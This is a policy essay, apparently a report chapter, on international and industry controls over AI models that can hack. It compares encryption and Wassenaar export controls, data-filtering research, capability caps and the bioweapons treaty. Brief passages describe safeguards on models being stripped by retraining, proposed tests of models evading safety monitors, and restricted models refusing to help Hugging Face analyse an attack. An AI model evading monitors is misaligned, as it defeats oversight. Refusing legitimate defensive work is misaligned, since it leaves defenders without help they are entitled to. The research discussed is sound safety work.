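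On 11 November 2026, participants at an international meeting adopted guidelines for companies that make, sell or finance hacking tools. Martin (2026) reports in *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms* that, under the guidelines, these companies should vet customers, build in technical safeguards, monitor misuse, and stop sales and support when serious misuse is a credible risk. Fourteen of the 43 governments represented at the meeting endorsed the guidelines, among them the United States, Germany, Italy and Japan.

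The Pall Mall Process guidelines for the offensive cyber industry are voluntary and carry no penalties, but governments can still put pressure on companies because they buy many of the tools and license their export. Campaigners had wanted mandatory kill switches and stronger checks on customers, according to *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process* (Starks, 2026). Allison Pytlak of the Stimson Center, a US think tank, said there was no clear way to track what countries were doing to keep their promises.

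An AI developer that sells an exploit-writing model resembles the companies the process was designed for. Participants discussed AI at the November meeting. On paper, OpenAI's Daybreak and Anthropic's verification programme already meet many of the guidelines. The guidelines would have more effect if governments applied them to resellers and smaller developers that do little vetting, and refused to buy from those that didn't comply.

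Martin reports that some participants in the process also accused Britain and France of wanting to restrict other countries' access to hacking tools while promoting their own industries. A group of countries with strong AI models would face the same suspicion if it wrote the rules for everyone else.

### The Paris Call

The Paris Call of 9 November deals directly with frontier AI. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) contains the full text, which commits the signatories to:

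- develop a common framework for evaluating models and managing their risks, including in cyber and biology;
- publish the non-sensitive results of evaluations in a standard format;
- share information about serious incidents and give early warning of emerging threats.

Developers also promise to build ways to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. This doesn't cover open-weight models running on other people's computers. The text acknowledges the danger of people removing safeguards from such models but doesn't prohibit publishing weights. It also doesn't specify who should hold the strongest systems or give any country a right to use them.

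The list of signatories changed quickly. On the first day, six countries, ten companies, and four research and civil society organisations had signed, according to Anadolu Agency's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı*. The Dutch government's list has nine countries, with Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom added, and nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI. Two weeks later, President Macron said 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed.

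Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, notes that the United States, China, Google and Meta were not among the original signers. The French group CeSIA complained that the text was weak because it sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The text asks for outside evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves developers considerable room to decide for themselves.

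Macron suggested putting pressure on those who stayed out by requiring companies to accept the principles before they could sell in a country's market. This could matter more than a signature for a company that wants European customers, but it would need legislation and wouldn't affect a government that developed a model for its own spies.

### The UN proposal

In September more than 20 leaders, including those of Finland and Norway, called for mandatory testing of frontier models and shared reporting of incidents. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that they also raised the possibility of a UN-backed institution to oversee the models.

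Guterres took up the idea at a summit in Barbados on 23 November. He asked governments to begin talks on a global framework and to develop it within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for countries that couldn't carry out the rules alone. The next day he told the Security Council that countries needed common methods to evaluate and verify risks, as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports.

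The proposal is for oversight rather than shared custody, so the weights would stay where they are. Countries have not yet agreed what an independent evaluator could demand to see. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to persuade governments to meet the deadline.

Participants at the Barbados summit also discussed what countries without frontier models need, and proposed shared regional pools of computing power. When asked, Mottley said her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off a foreign developer's models in an emergency, and that she wanted it to be a condition of sale. Such a switch would protect Barbados from a model that misbehaved inside the country's own networks, but not from an attacker using the same model elsewhere.

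### Verification, rivalry and sharing a weapon

Opponents of international control doubt that anyone could verify an agreement, because a country could allow inspectors into its largest data centres and run a copied model somewhere else. Supporters can reply that inspection is worthwhile even if it misses some violations, since a state that had to keep a large training project secret would work more slowly, and one of its own employees might expose it. This reply is strong for rules about training new models but weak for a ban on possessing existing ones, because inspectors would have almost no way to check compliance with such a ban.

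Inspection could also leak secrets, because an inspector who can examine a model closely enough to understand it may learn how to build or steal it. To address a similar problem with nuclear weapons, British and Norwegian scientists built a device intended to measure a supposed warhead and show only whether it passed, without revealing its design. Someone inspecting an AI model could likewise receive a fingerprint or a test score instead of the weights, but both sides would have to trust the equipment that produced it.

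Rivalry may stop governments from agreeing to any of this. Guterres himself warned in September that "isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied" pauses would not solve the problem, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). A government that thinks it is ahead has little reason to accept limits, and one that is behind may suspect the limits are meant to keep it there, which is partly why the Baruch Plan failed.

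Yet rivals sometimes cooperate. The United States and the Soviet Union both supported the eradication of smallpox during the Cold War. They also backed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, after the American nuclear monopoly had ended and both wanted to stop others from getting the bomb. Washington and Beijing might agree to warn each other about criminals using AI against banks or power grids well before either let inspectors see its military systems.

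Sharing a dangerous technology can also help it spread. Canada supplied India with a research reactor, and the United States provided heavy water for it, on the understanding that India would use it peacefully. India used plutonium from that reactor in its first nuclear test, in 1974. The risk could be worse for an international body with its own offensive-capable model, because staff from every member state might have a chance to copy the weights, and a list of unpatched flaws would be useful to every member's intelligence services.

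A supplier can reduce the risk by sharing access instead of weights, or by sending flaws straight to the people who can fix them. It could then cut off a partner that misused the model, which Canada could not do with the reactor it supplied. But that power made allies uneasy in June. An access agreement could limit it by listing the grounds for suspension and providing for a quick review by someone outside the supplier's government. The supplier could still act at once if it saw an attack under way.

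## The case for wide access and stronger defences

Some security experts think nobody, whether a developer, government, licensing body or international agency, can enforce limits for long on who may use the strongest models. They would let most people use AI systems with offensive capabilities and focus on making computers harder to attack.

Bruce Schneier, a security technologist who teaches public policy at Harvard, makes this case most bluntly. In *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, Schneier (2026) calls selected access, export controls, refusals to answer certain questions, kill switches and pauses in research all "futile". Most of these measures apply in only one country, and most have no effect on models that people run on their own computers. He thinks any American lead lasts only a few months.

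Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable and the State of AI*, also thinks custodians are guarding only part of the capability. A model works inside a harness, the ordinary software that gives it tools and directs its steps. The Czech company Aisle reproduced Anthropic's published Mythos findings with a smaller, cheaper model and a more sophisticated harness. Schneier points out that anyone can improve a harness without a data centre.

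Aisle's result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because finding a flaw is easier once somebody has published it. The gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and the Astra models on AISI's hardest range also shows that the underlying model still matters a great deal.

### The letter against the June directive

On 14 June, two days after the government's letter took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline, a group of security professionals asked officials to reverse the decision. SC Media reports that Alex Stamos, chief product officer of the security company Corridor, led the effort and that more than 100 people signed the request.

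The *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections* (Stamos et al., 2026) accepted that Mythos-class models are "quite good" at finding flaws and turning them into exploits. But many of the signatories already used other models every day to audit code and rehearse attacks. They also disputed that the research behind the directive showed anything offensive. As they understood it, the researchers had asked Fable whether a piece of code was insecure, and any model meant to write secure code has to be able to answer that.

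Not all of the signatories wanted AI regulation. If regulation came, they wanted it to include scientific evaluations, democratic rule-making and time for companies to fix problems, and to be no more restrictive than public safety required. Many worked for companies that sell security products, so they had a commercial interest in keeping the models available. They were also among the people who would have to deal with any attacks.

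### Numbers, repairs and money

Supporters of wide access expect far more people to use these models for defence than for attack. Anthropic itself estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need the most advanced tools. Fixing a vulnerability also has a lasting benefit. Mozilla used Mythos to find 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser and fixed them, so attackers can no longer use them against anyone who has installed the update.

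Schneier (2026), in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?*, expects developers to run such checks routinely while they write software, which would eventually give defenders the advantage. He is more pessimistic about the next few years because many systems can't be patched, many owners don't install patches, and exploiting a flaw seems easier than fixing it.

The number of defenders matters less than how quickly their repairs spread, because one attacker can use the same exploit against thousands of organisations. Mozilla made its repairs while Anthropic was restricting access to Mythos, so its success is good evidence for giving defenders strong models, but it doesn't show that everyone should have them.

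The attack on Hugging Face is a better example of the harm a restriction can do. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, its staff wanted to use AI to analyse the attack. According to Schneier, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were no help because of their limits on cyber work, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. An emergency route to a restricted model might have solved this problem too, but Hugging Face had no such route that weekend, when it needed help.

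Security firms have long argued that defenders learn from published attack tools. SpecterOps (2026) gives the example of PowerView, whose functions the company built into the first data collector for BloodHound, a program that maps chains of permissions through a network. An attacker can follow such a chain from an ordinary account to a powerful one, and a defender who sees the same map can decide where to break the chain. SpecterOps has an interest in the practice, however, and PowerView still left attackers to do most of the work, whereas a model that carries out the whole attack removes more of the difficulty.

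*We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), an essay from the Stimson Center, a US think tank, argues that officials and companies are putting their money and attention into restricting models and neglecting the systems for fixing flaws, which already receive more reports than they can handle. It calls for faster patching and for tools that detect intruders by their behaviour, which can work even when nobody knows which flaw the intruder used.

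Its main evidence on money is the Trump administration's proposal to cut $700 million from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's 2027 budget. The cut looks hard to defend when officials are warning about AI attacks. But nothing suggests that the money went to controls on models, or that the agency would have kept it if Mythos had been on general sale. Glasswing also paid for repairs while restricting access.

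The essay has better evidence that restrictions give companies too much power. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it used a weaker model to answer requests that looked like attempts at distillation, without telling users. Researchers objected, and Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible two days after the release. Until then, a researcher could have published results from the wrong model without knowing it.

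### Publishing the weights or selling access

The strong form of the case for wide access is that developers should publish the weights of capable models, so that anyone can run and change them. Schneier comes close to this position in calling for public funding of open models and harnesses. The Stimson Center opposes security restrictions on developing open models, and says poorer countries can adapt these models cheaply to their own needs. A hospital could also run an open model on its own machines without sending patient data abroad. Neither Schneier nor the Stimson Center asks Anthropic to publish the weights of Mythos.

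In the moderate form, developers sell their models to everyone with ordinary safeguards and restrict only the most dangerous functions. Stamos relied on a similar distinction in June. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reports his view that only the Mythos models, which were already limited to vetted users, could turn a demonstration of a flaw into a fully autonomous chain of attacks. Fable users could not give the model the whole Linux kernel and ask for every security bug. Lifting the directive would therefore have restored public access to Fable and left Anthropic's own limits on Mythos in place.

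OpenAI calls its version "controlled acceleration", according to CEPA, a US policy institute. By the end of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were both selling their models on roughly these terms.

The two forms depend on different predictions. If every capability spreads within months, as Schneier believes, then limits on the most dangerous functions are nearly as futile as limits on whole models. Supporters of the moderate form must believe that those functions take longer to spread, or that even a short delay is worth having. Schneier conceded in June that a delay might be useful if governments used it to agree on a response, but he saw no way for them to do so. The Stimson Center also accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, because it was the first model of its kind.

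Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI and Anthropic, which run the restrictions, joined more than 100 other companies in publicly warning organisations that they had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks.

### A tiered scheme for open weights

Developers don't have to choose between publishing a model's weights and keeping them entirely to themselves. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, a report from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, propose to make a model more open only as its developer shows that it is safe. They describe the levels without numbering them:

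| Model | What the developer releases | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Below agreed danger thresholds | The weights | Everyone |
| Above a threshold, but with clear scientific benefit | The weights, through a verified-access programme | Researchers with recognised credentials |
| Also above a threshold, where researchers can work without the weights | A sandbox, in which they can experiment with the model but not copy it | A wider group of researchers and developers |
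| Too dangerous for any of these | Nothing | Nobody outside the developer |

Government AI safety institutes would lead the work on thresholds and test models against specific threats, with help from experts in fields such as biosecurity. A developer might then have to present a safety case, which sets out precise claims about the model's safety and the evidence for each.

The scheme responds to an inconsistency that Özcan and her co-authors saw in 2025. Anthropic had warned that Claude Opus 4 might help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and kept the weights private. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, then published an updated model that scored higher on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure help with weapons, so they can't show that DeepSeek's model was as dangerous, and no common standard required anyone to test whether it was.

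Verified access to weights is the riskiest part of the plan. Özcan and colleagues borrow the idea from medical databases such as UK Biobank, which let approved researchers work with sensitive records. A leak from such a database can seriously harm the people whose records it holds, but a leaked model would give its abilities to anyone who found a copy. The sandbox avoids this risk and gives researchers much of what they need, though they would still depend on whoever runs it.

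Like a national licensing law, the scheme has little power over foreign developers. It could still help governments and companies decide what to publish.

### Export controls on encryption

Opponents of the June directive compared it with an American dispute of the 1990s. Kehl, Wilson and Bankston (2015) drew lessons from that dispute in *Doomed to Repeat History*, and Kevin Bankston signed the letter about Fable eleven years later.

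Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it. The US government treated strong encryption as a munition and required companies to get a licence before selling it abroad. Officials feared that strong encryption would stop them from tracking criminals and terrorists.

The strength of a well-designed encryption system depends on the length of its key, because each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker may have to try. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many. Project DISCO describes how export limits on key length led companies to develop weaker "export-grade" products for foreign customers.

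The controls affected individuals as well as companies. Phil Zimmermann wrote PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread abroad. From 1993 to 1996 the federal government investigated whether he had exported munitions without a licence. It also promoted the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls but gave officials a way to decrypt them.

By then the controls were becoming less effective at stopping the spread of encryption, according to *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, a history of the policy. They applied mainly at borders, which software could cross over a telephone line. WilmerHale's *New Encryption Export Regulations May Be Changed Again Soon* adds that foreign companies already sold comparable products under looser rules. The controls were therefore reducing American firms' sales while doing little to keep encryption from anyone.

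The US government loosened its controls on encryption exports in steps. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, in 1998 it relaxed the rules on 56-bit products and let companies export stronger ones to certain customers, such as insurers. In September 1999 it announced that companies could export products with keys of any length to most customers after a technical review, except in countries it classed as state sponsors of terrorism. It published the new rules in January 2000.

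Diffie and Landau (2000) write in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* that the industry saw the result of this "protracted tug of war" as a victory. The policy survived the attacks of September 2001, as they noted in a later article, *September 11th Did Not Change Cryptography Policy*.

Export-grade encryption did harm long after the rules changed. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted it, so an attacker between a user and a site could trick the connection into using a key weak enough to break. The export restriction had left a flaw in products that Americans used too.

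### The Wassenaar controls on intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of about 40 countries that agree on which military and dual-use goods need an export licence, then write the controls into their own laws. Hinck (2018), in *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*, explains that Britain and France proposed the 2013 additions to the controls after the Arab Spring, when it emerged that repressive governments had used Western software to spy on dissidents.

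The members first defined "intrusion software". It had to be designed or modified to avoid monitoring tools or defeat a computer's protections, and it also had to do at least one of two things:

- take data from a device, or change data on it;
- change a program's "standard execution path" so that it runs instructions from outside.

The controls applied to products specially designed to create, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and to technology for developing it. They did not cover the intrusion software itself, apparently so that researchers could still exchange samples of malicious code.

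Bratus, Capelis and colleagues (2014), in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement’s Definitions of Intrusion Software and Controlled Items*, traced the fault to the drafting of this definition, which described a technique as though it had only one use. A spy changes a program's execution path to take over a phone, but developers do the same with Microsoft's Detours library to apply security patches, monitor software and find bugs. BlackICE, an early personal firewall for Windows, used the same technique to install itself. The definition exempted a few kinds of tool by name, such as debuggers, but left out many others that researchers relied on.

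Researchers improve security largely by automating their work, and the Wassenaar export controls covered the tools they use to do so. The Register's *Infosec controls relaxed a little after latest Wassenaar meeting* (2017) notes that Metasploit, a widely used program for testing whether known exploits work on a network, could have needed an export licence. Officials who helped draft the controls told Privacy International that they had never meant to cover legitimate research tools, but Privacy International's *Export controls and the implications for security research tools* still raises concerns about the clause on technology for development.

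The Commerce Department proposed an even broader American version in 2015, with no exception for security research. It would have required licences for commercial products that test networks by attacking them, and potentially for any exploit that a researcher sent abroad or shared with a foreign national.

The licensing rules were already disrupting research. eWeek's *Tech Allies Lobby to Keep U.S. Rule From Fettering Security Research* reports that the Zero Day Initiative, which buys information about flaws from researchers, pulled its Pwn2Own hacking contest from a November conference because it could not get licences quickly enough. After many objections, the department withdrew its proposal.

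American negotiators failed to change the international text in 2016 but succeeded in December 2017:

| Problem with the 2013 text | Change in 2017 |
|---|---|
| It covered software specially designed to operate or communicate with intrusion software | It covered software specially designed for "command and control" of intrusion software |
| It could catch programs that update other software | It exempted updates authorised by the system's owner or operator |
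| Researchers might need a licence to share technical details of a flaw or an attack | It exempted vulnerability disclosure and responses to cyber incidents |

The members kept the broad definition, so Hinck thought it was still unclear how the rules treated legitimate tools used for other purposes.

Bratus and colleagues had proposed a more thorough fix, which was to control software that sends data out of a computer without informed permission from its user or administrator. This would still have covered surveillance products, because spies need to get the data out, but it would usually not have covered firewalls or patching tools.

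An AI safeguard that blocks a technique because attackers use it can repeat the Wassenaar mistake. The signatories of the June letter thought the government had done this by treating a search for insecure code as an offensive capability. A rule based on permission would be better, but developers would have to vet their users to apply it, which supporters of wide access hoped to avoid.

### How well the precedents fit

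The security company Corgea called the June controls a sequel to the encryption dispute: "Same movie. Same argument." In both cases, officials tried to control software by nationality, foreign alternatives were available, and the restrictions also affected people who were trying to protect themselves.

But encryption mainly protects the person who uses it. A criminal can use it to make an investigation harder, but encrypting a message doesn't let him break into a bank. An automated attacker harms people who never chose to use the model. If one user in 10,000 is malicious, wide access to encryption still leaves the other 9,999 safer, while wide access to an attack system may expose all of them to that one user.

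Encryption also gives defenders an unusually large advantage. Adding a bit to a key makes almost no extra work for its user but doubles the work of an attacker who tries every key. AI doesn't guarantee defenders such an advantage, because they have to keep finding and repairing flaws. One programmer could write PGP, whereas training a leading model takes a large data centre, so governments have fewer producers to control.

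The Wassenaar case is a closer precedent for AI, since intrusion tools can harm other people. It shows that a badly written control can hurt defenders even when its purpose is sound. But the members narrowed the controls and kept them, so the case doesn't show that controls are useless. The encryption rules of 2000 also kept a technical review and excluded some countries. Both precedents therefore support the moderate form of wide access better than the strong one.

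### Weights that nobody can recall

Opponents of the strong form reply that a mistake would be permanent, because open-weight models have "no undo button", as Özcan and her co-authors put it. A government could withdraw an export rule, as in January 2000, or restore Fable after 18 days, but it could not recall published weights. Waiting for proof of catastrophic misuse is also dangerous, because by then the model would already be widely distributed.

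Supporters of wide access answer that withholding one model doesn't withdraw those already released. By the end of July Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, had published Kimi K3, which Schneier considers a rival to the leading American models. If an American developer kept a similar model private, some honest defenders couldn't use it, but attackers could still download Kimi K3. Supporters also argue that openness lets many outsiders look for faults, rather than leaving the search to the developer's staff.

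This answer is convincing when an equally capable open model already exists, because publishing another adds little danger. It is much weaker when a developer is the first to publish a capability, because that gives every attacker something they could not yet get. Even if another developer would have published it a few months later, a hospital could be attacked in the meantime. The case for publishing therefore depends on how far behind open models are and how many repairs defenders can finish before those models catch up.

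Security fixes are slow to reach some of the people who need them most. In 2017, criminals using leaked US government exploits hit many computers whose owners had not installed an available patch. A utility running old equipment may have no patch to install, so a programme of stronger defences would have to pay for replacement equipment as well as for finding flaws.

The answer is even weaker in biology, because people can't be patched the way software can. Özcan and her co-authors propose closer oversight of laboratory equipment and of the materials needed to make a weapon, which would strengthen protection where an attacker has to turn a model's advice into physical work. These measures could stop some attackers whatever model they used, but they also restrict access, to the laboratory instead of the AI system.

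## The case for keeping the capability out of AI systems

Some people think nobody should hold an AI system with dangerous offensive capabilities, because any custodian might misuse it or let someone steal it. Safeguards don't solve this problem, because they leave the capabilities in the model's weights. If the model never learns them, there is less to steal or misuse.

Supporters of this view may favor any of three policies. A developer can remove specific dangerous knowledge from a model and keep the rest. Developers can agree to cap how capable their models become, or a law can require them to. Governments can ban a whole class of system, as they banned biological weapons in 1972.

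### Removing knowledge from a model

A language model picks up most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of documents. A developer can filter dangerous documents out of that collection before pretraining. The developer can also train the finished model to lose dangerous knowledge, which researchers call unlearning. Unlearning is cheaper because the developer doesn't have to repeat pretraining, but it often hides the knowledge without deleting it. A few hundred steps of further training can usually bring it back.

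O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether filtering lasts longer. They built a two-stage filter to produce models that knew little about the biology closest to weapons work. A program first searched each document for blocklisted terms, such as "pathogen". More than 90% of documents contained too few of these terms to cause concern and skipped the second stage. A small language model, trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, then judged the rest. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing as the training. Their strictest version omitted the second stage and dropped every document the blocklist caught, which was over 8% of the total.

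The researchers then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, and tested them on a public set of multiple-choice questions about dual-use biology. Someone who always picked the longest of the four answers would score 46%, so they removed questions that other models could guess and ran a second test that didn't show the choices together. The filtered models did no better than chance on this second test, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

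The researchers next tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this retraining as models protected by earlier methods. One of those methods, circuit breaking, scrambles a finished model's internal activity on dangerous topics. It quickly stopped working even when the researchers retrained the model on ordinary Wikipedia text, which did not restore the missing knowledge in the filtered models.

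This is good evidence that the approach would withstand a casual attacker, but the retraining took only about 17 hours on two advanced chips, and a criminal group could afford far more. The models were also small, and a test of facts is a poor measure of whether a model could guide someone through months of laboratory work.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information it is given, which matters more as models learn to search the web. When O'Brien and colleagues gave a filtered model a scientific abstract containing the answer to a question, it answered well. Circuit breaking reduced this problem, but no defence they tried withstood retraining combined with supplied text. They point out that a person who can find the right paper could read it without a model. The weakness may even be useful if the model stays on the developer's computers, because the developer could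 connect it to a restricted library only when a vetted biologist was using it.

Research in 2026 has mostly focused on how filtering behaves in larger models and how hard it is to undo. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), Rathi and Radford removed individual pieces of text instead of whole documents. In models of up to 1.8 billion weights, filtering reduced the unwanted ability more as the models got bigger, which is encouraging because commercial models are much larger. They also found that a developer could restore the missing material fairly efficiently, while an outsider would need far more resources. Filtering therefore protects against thieves better than it protects against the developer, which is a problem for people who trust no custodian.

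Filtering may be less secure in models that work directly with biological sequences. The developers of Evo 2, which models DNA, left some viral genomes out of its training data, and other researchers later improved some of its dual-use abilities by training it on those genomes. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) proposes measuring how much computing it takes to restore an ability lost through filtering, which is a better test than whether someone can restore it at all. The paper applies this test to protein models of several sizes, trained with different amounts of filtering.

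*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) trains a model to withhold hazardous knowledge instead of removing it, by putting a marker in front of each hazardous sentence during extra training. Across five models, this suppressed dangerous answers while keeping 93% of the original score on a broad test of knowledge. But the knowledge stays in the weights, so the objection to custody still applies.

### Why hacking skill is harder to remove

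Much of the danger in biology depends on specialised facts, such as which mutations help a virus spread through the air. These facts appear in a small share of all documents, and a model can write software or explain tax law without them. Removing them would make a model less useful to vaccine researchers, but that is a fairly small group.

Skill at finding software flaws has no such boundary. The signatories of the June letter about Fable pointed out that a model meant to write secure code has to recognise insecure code. Even if a developer deleted every article about exploits from the training data, the model could rediscover many of the techniques by reading code. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that filtering seems to work better against broad domains of knowledge than against narrower behaviours.

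Anthropic wrote in April that it had not explicitly trained Claude Mythos Preview to attack computers. It described the skill as "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". If that is right, a developer can't build a model that programs well without also giving it the ability to hack.

In *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026), AI researcher Beren Millidge suspects that most of Claude Mythos's improvement came from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and gets a reward for success. Hacking suits this method because a computer can check whether an attack worked. If Mythos practised on hacking tasks, Anthropic could have chosen to leave them out.

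Anthropic knows how it trained the model and Millidge was guessing from outside, so the company's account deserves more weight. That account is also more convenient for Anthropic, because a skill nobody intended looks less like the company's decision. Both explanations could be partly true. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6-Cyber extra training in attack techniques, which shows that developers have some training they could leave out. But a model without that training would keep whatever it had learned from ordinary programming, and defenders would lose the kind of help that Mozilla got from Mythos.

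### Capping how capable models become

If developers can't remove a model's hacking skill without also removing its programming skill, they could limit its general ability instead. In November and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic argued publicly about how to do this. Both were mainly worried about losing control of superintelligence and about AI systems improving themselves without human oversight, but a cap on general ability would also limit how good models became at hacking.

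Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, began the exchange on 22 November. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln *p*)

Here *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that came next. Suppose a model gives the correct token a probability of 1/2 the first time and 1/8 the second. Its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing at random among four tokens each time. A better model has a lower perplexity. Developers usually quote the logarithm of perplexity, which they also call pretraining loss.

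OpenAI published this figure for 13 of its models. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. It also cites Pachocki as saying that transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics began to emerge below 0.8. Progress also sped up. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), a study for the independent evaluator METR, calculates that the score fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards.

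On 30 November Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, turned the measure into a broader proposal. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. These limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew, but a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what models did. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the post doesn't specify where that limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

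Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and welcomed shared measures, but thought loss was a poor basis for a limit because it ignores reinforcement learning. The figures he used, which Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports, compare the loss of four OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks:

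| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A cap at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the most capable of the four. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) summarises Anthropic's concern that a cap would lead developers to push reinforcement learning harder, which has alignment problems of its own. This is a serious gap for offensive capability because, if Millidge is right about Mythos, a developer could train a much better hacking model while staying well below the cap.

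Kaplan would replace the single number with three measures: a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether models can evade safety monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors would work inside the companies to check the results. This approach is harder to evade than a loss limit, but none of the measures directly tests skill at attack, and a specialised hacking model could have a modest overall capability score.

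*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026), by Larsen, Lifland and Westover of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, describes other ways around a loss limit. A model that never gave any probability to the letter Z would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick but might miss subtler ones. Companies could also keep inventing better training methods while the limit was in force. If someone then stole those methods, or a company broke the agreement, capabilities could jump almost to the level they would have reached without the limit. Larsen and colleagues still support the limit because it would delay progress and give companies a standard they could improve.

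A cap on cyber capability in December 2026 comes late. Models below 0.8 already exist, so a limit at the current level would leave GPT-6.2 Astra in use and restrict only its successors. A voluntary cap also depends on competitors joining, which is one reason to prefer a legal cap, such as one imposed under the draft SAFE AI Act's power to limit capability growth.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

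Governments have banned a whole class of weapon before. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited using biological weapons in war. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in 1975, went further and prohibited countries from developing, making or keeping them.

The Biological Weapons Convention bars countries from having biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities" that protective or other peaceful purposes do not justify, rather than listing forbidden germs. It therefore allows a laboratory to grow anthrax to test a vaccine but forbids an army to fill bombs with it. This wording covers organisms that nobody had made in 1972. It also makes violations hard to prove, because much of the equipment for making a vaccine can make a weapon.

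The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. The United States accepted these terms partly because it had already given up the weapons. President Nixon had ended the offensive programme in 1969, when his advisers saw little military need for biological weapons in a country with nuclear ones.

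The Soviet Union helped draft the treaty, signed it and then expanded its own programme. From the early 1970s an organisation called Biopreparat, which presented itself as a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise, developed weapons in secret. The programme as a whole employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and the smallpox that Alibek later described. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people downwind, and Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat.

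Foreign governments suspected the truth but couldn't inspect the site. They learned the size of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992 that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk deaths. Alibek has said he believed for years that the Americans were secretly continuing their programme too. Without inspection, the United States had no good way to show him that it had stopped.

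Countries spent more than six years negotiating an inspection system. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would still miss cheating and might expose commercial secrets and defensive research.

A ban on offensive AI would be harder to enforce than the Biological Weapons Convention. A copied model needs only a rack of chips, which is easier to hide than the factories and thousands of staff that Biopreparat, the Soviet bioweapons program, needed. A test based on purpose, like the convention's, would also permit almost any cyber model, since its owner could call it defensive. A test based on ability would catch more models, including the ones defenders use. Governments also have less reason to give up these systems than Nixon had to give up biological weapons, because their intelligence agencies reportedly already use them.

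A ban on the capability is easier to defend for biology, because the Biological Weapons Convention already prohibits the weapons themselves. A model trained specifically to design biological weapons would have no legitimate users, and a developer could leave that ability out without making its product worse at programming.

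## Whether restriction gives defenders enough time

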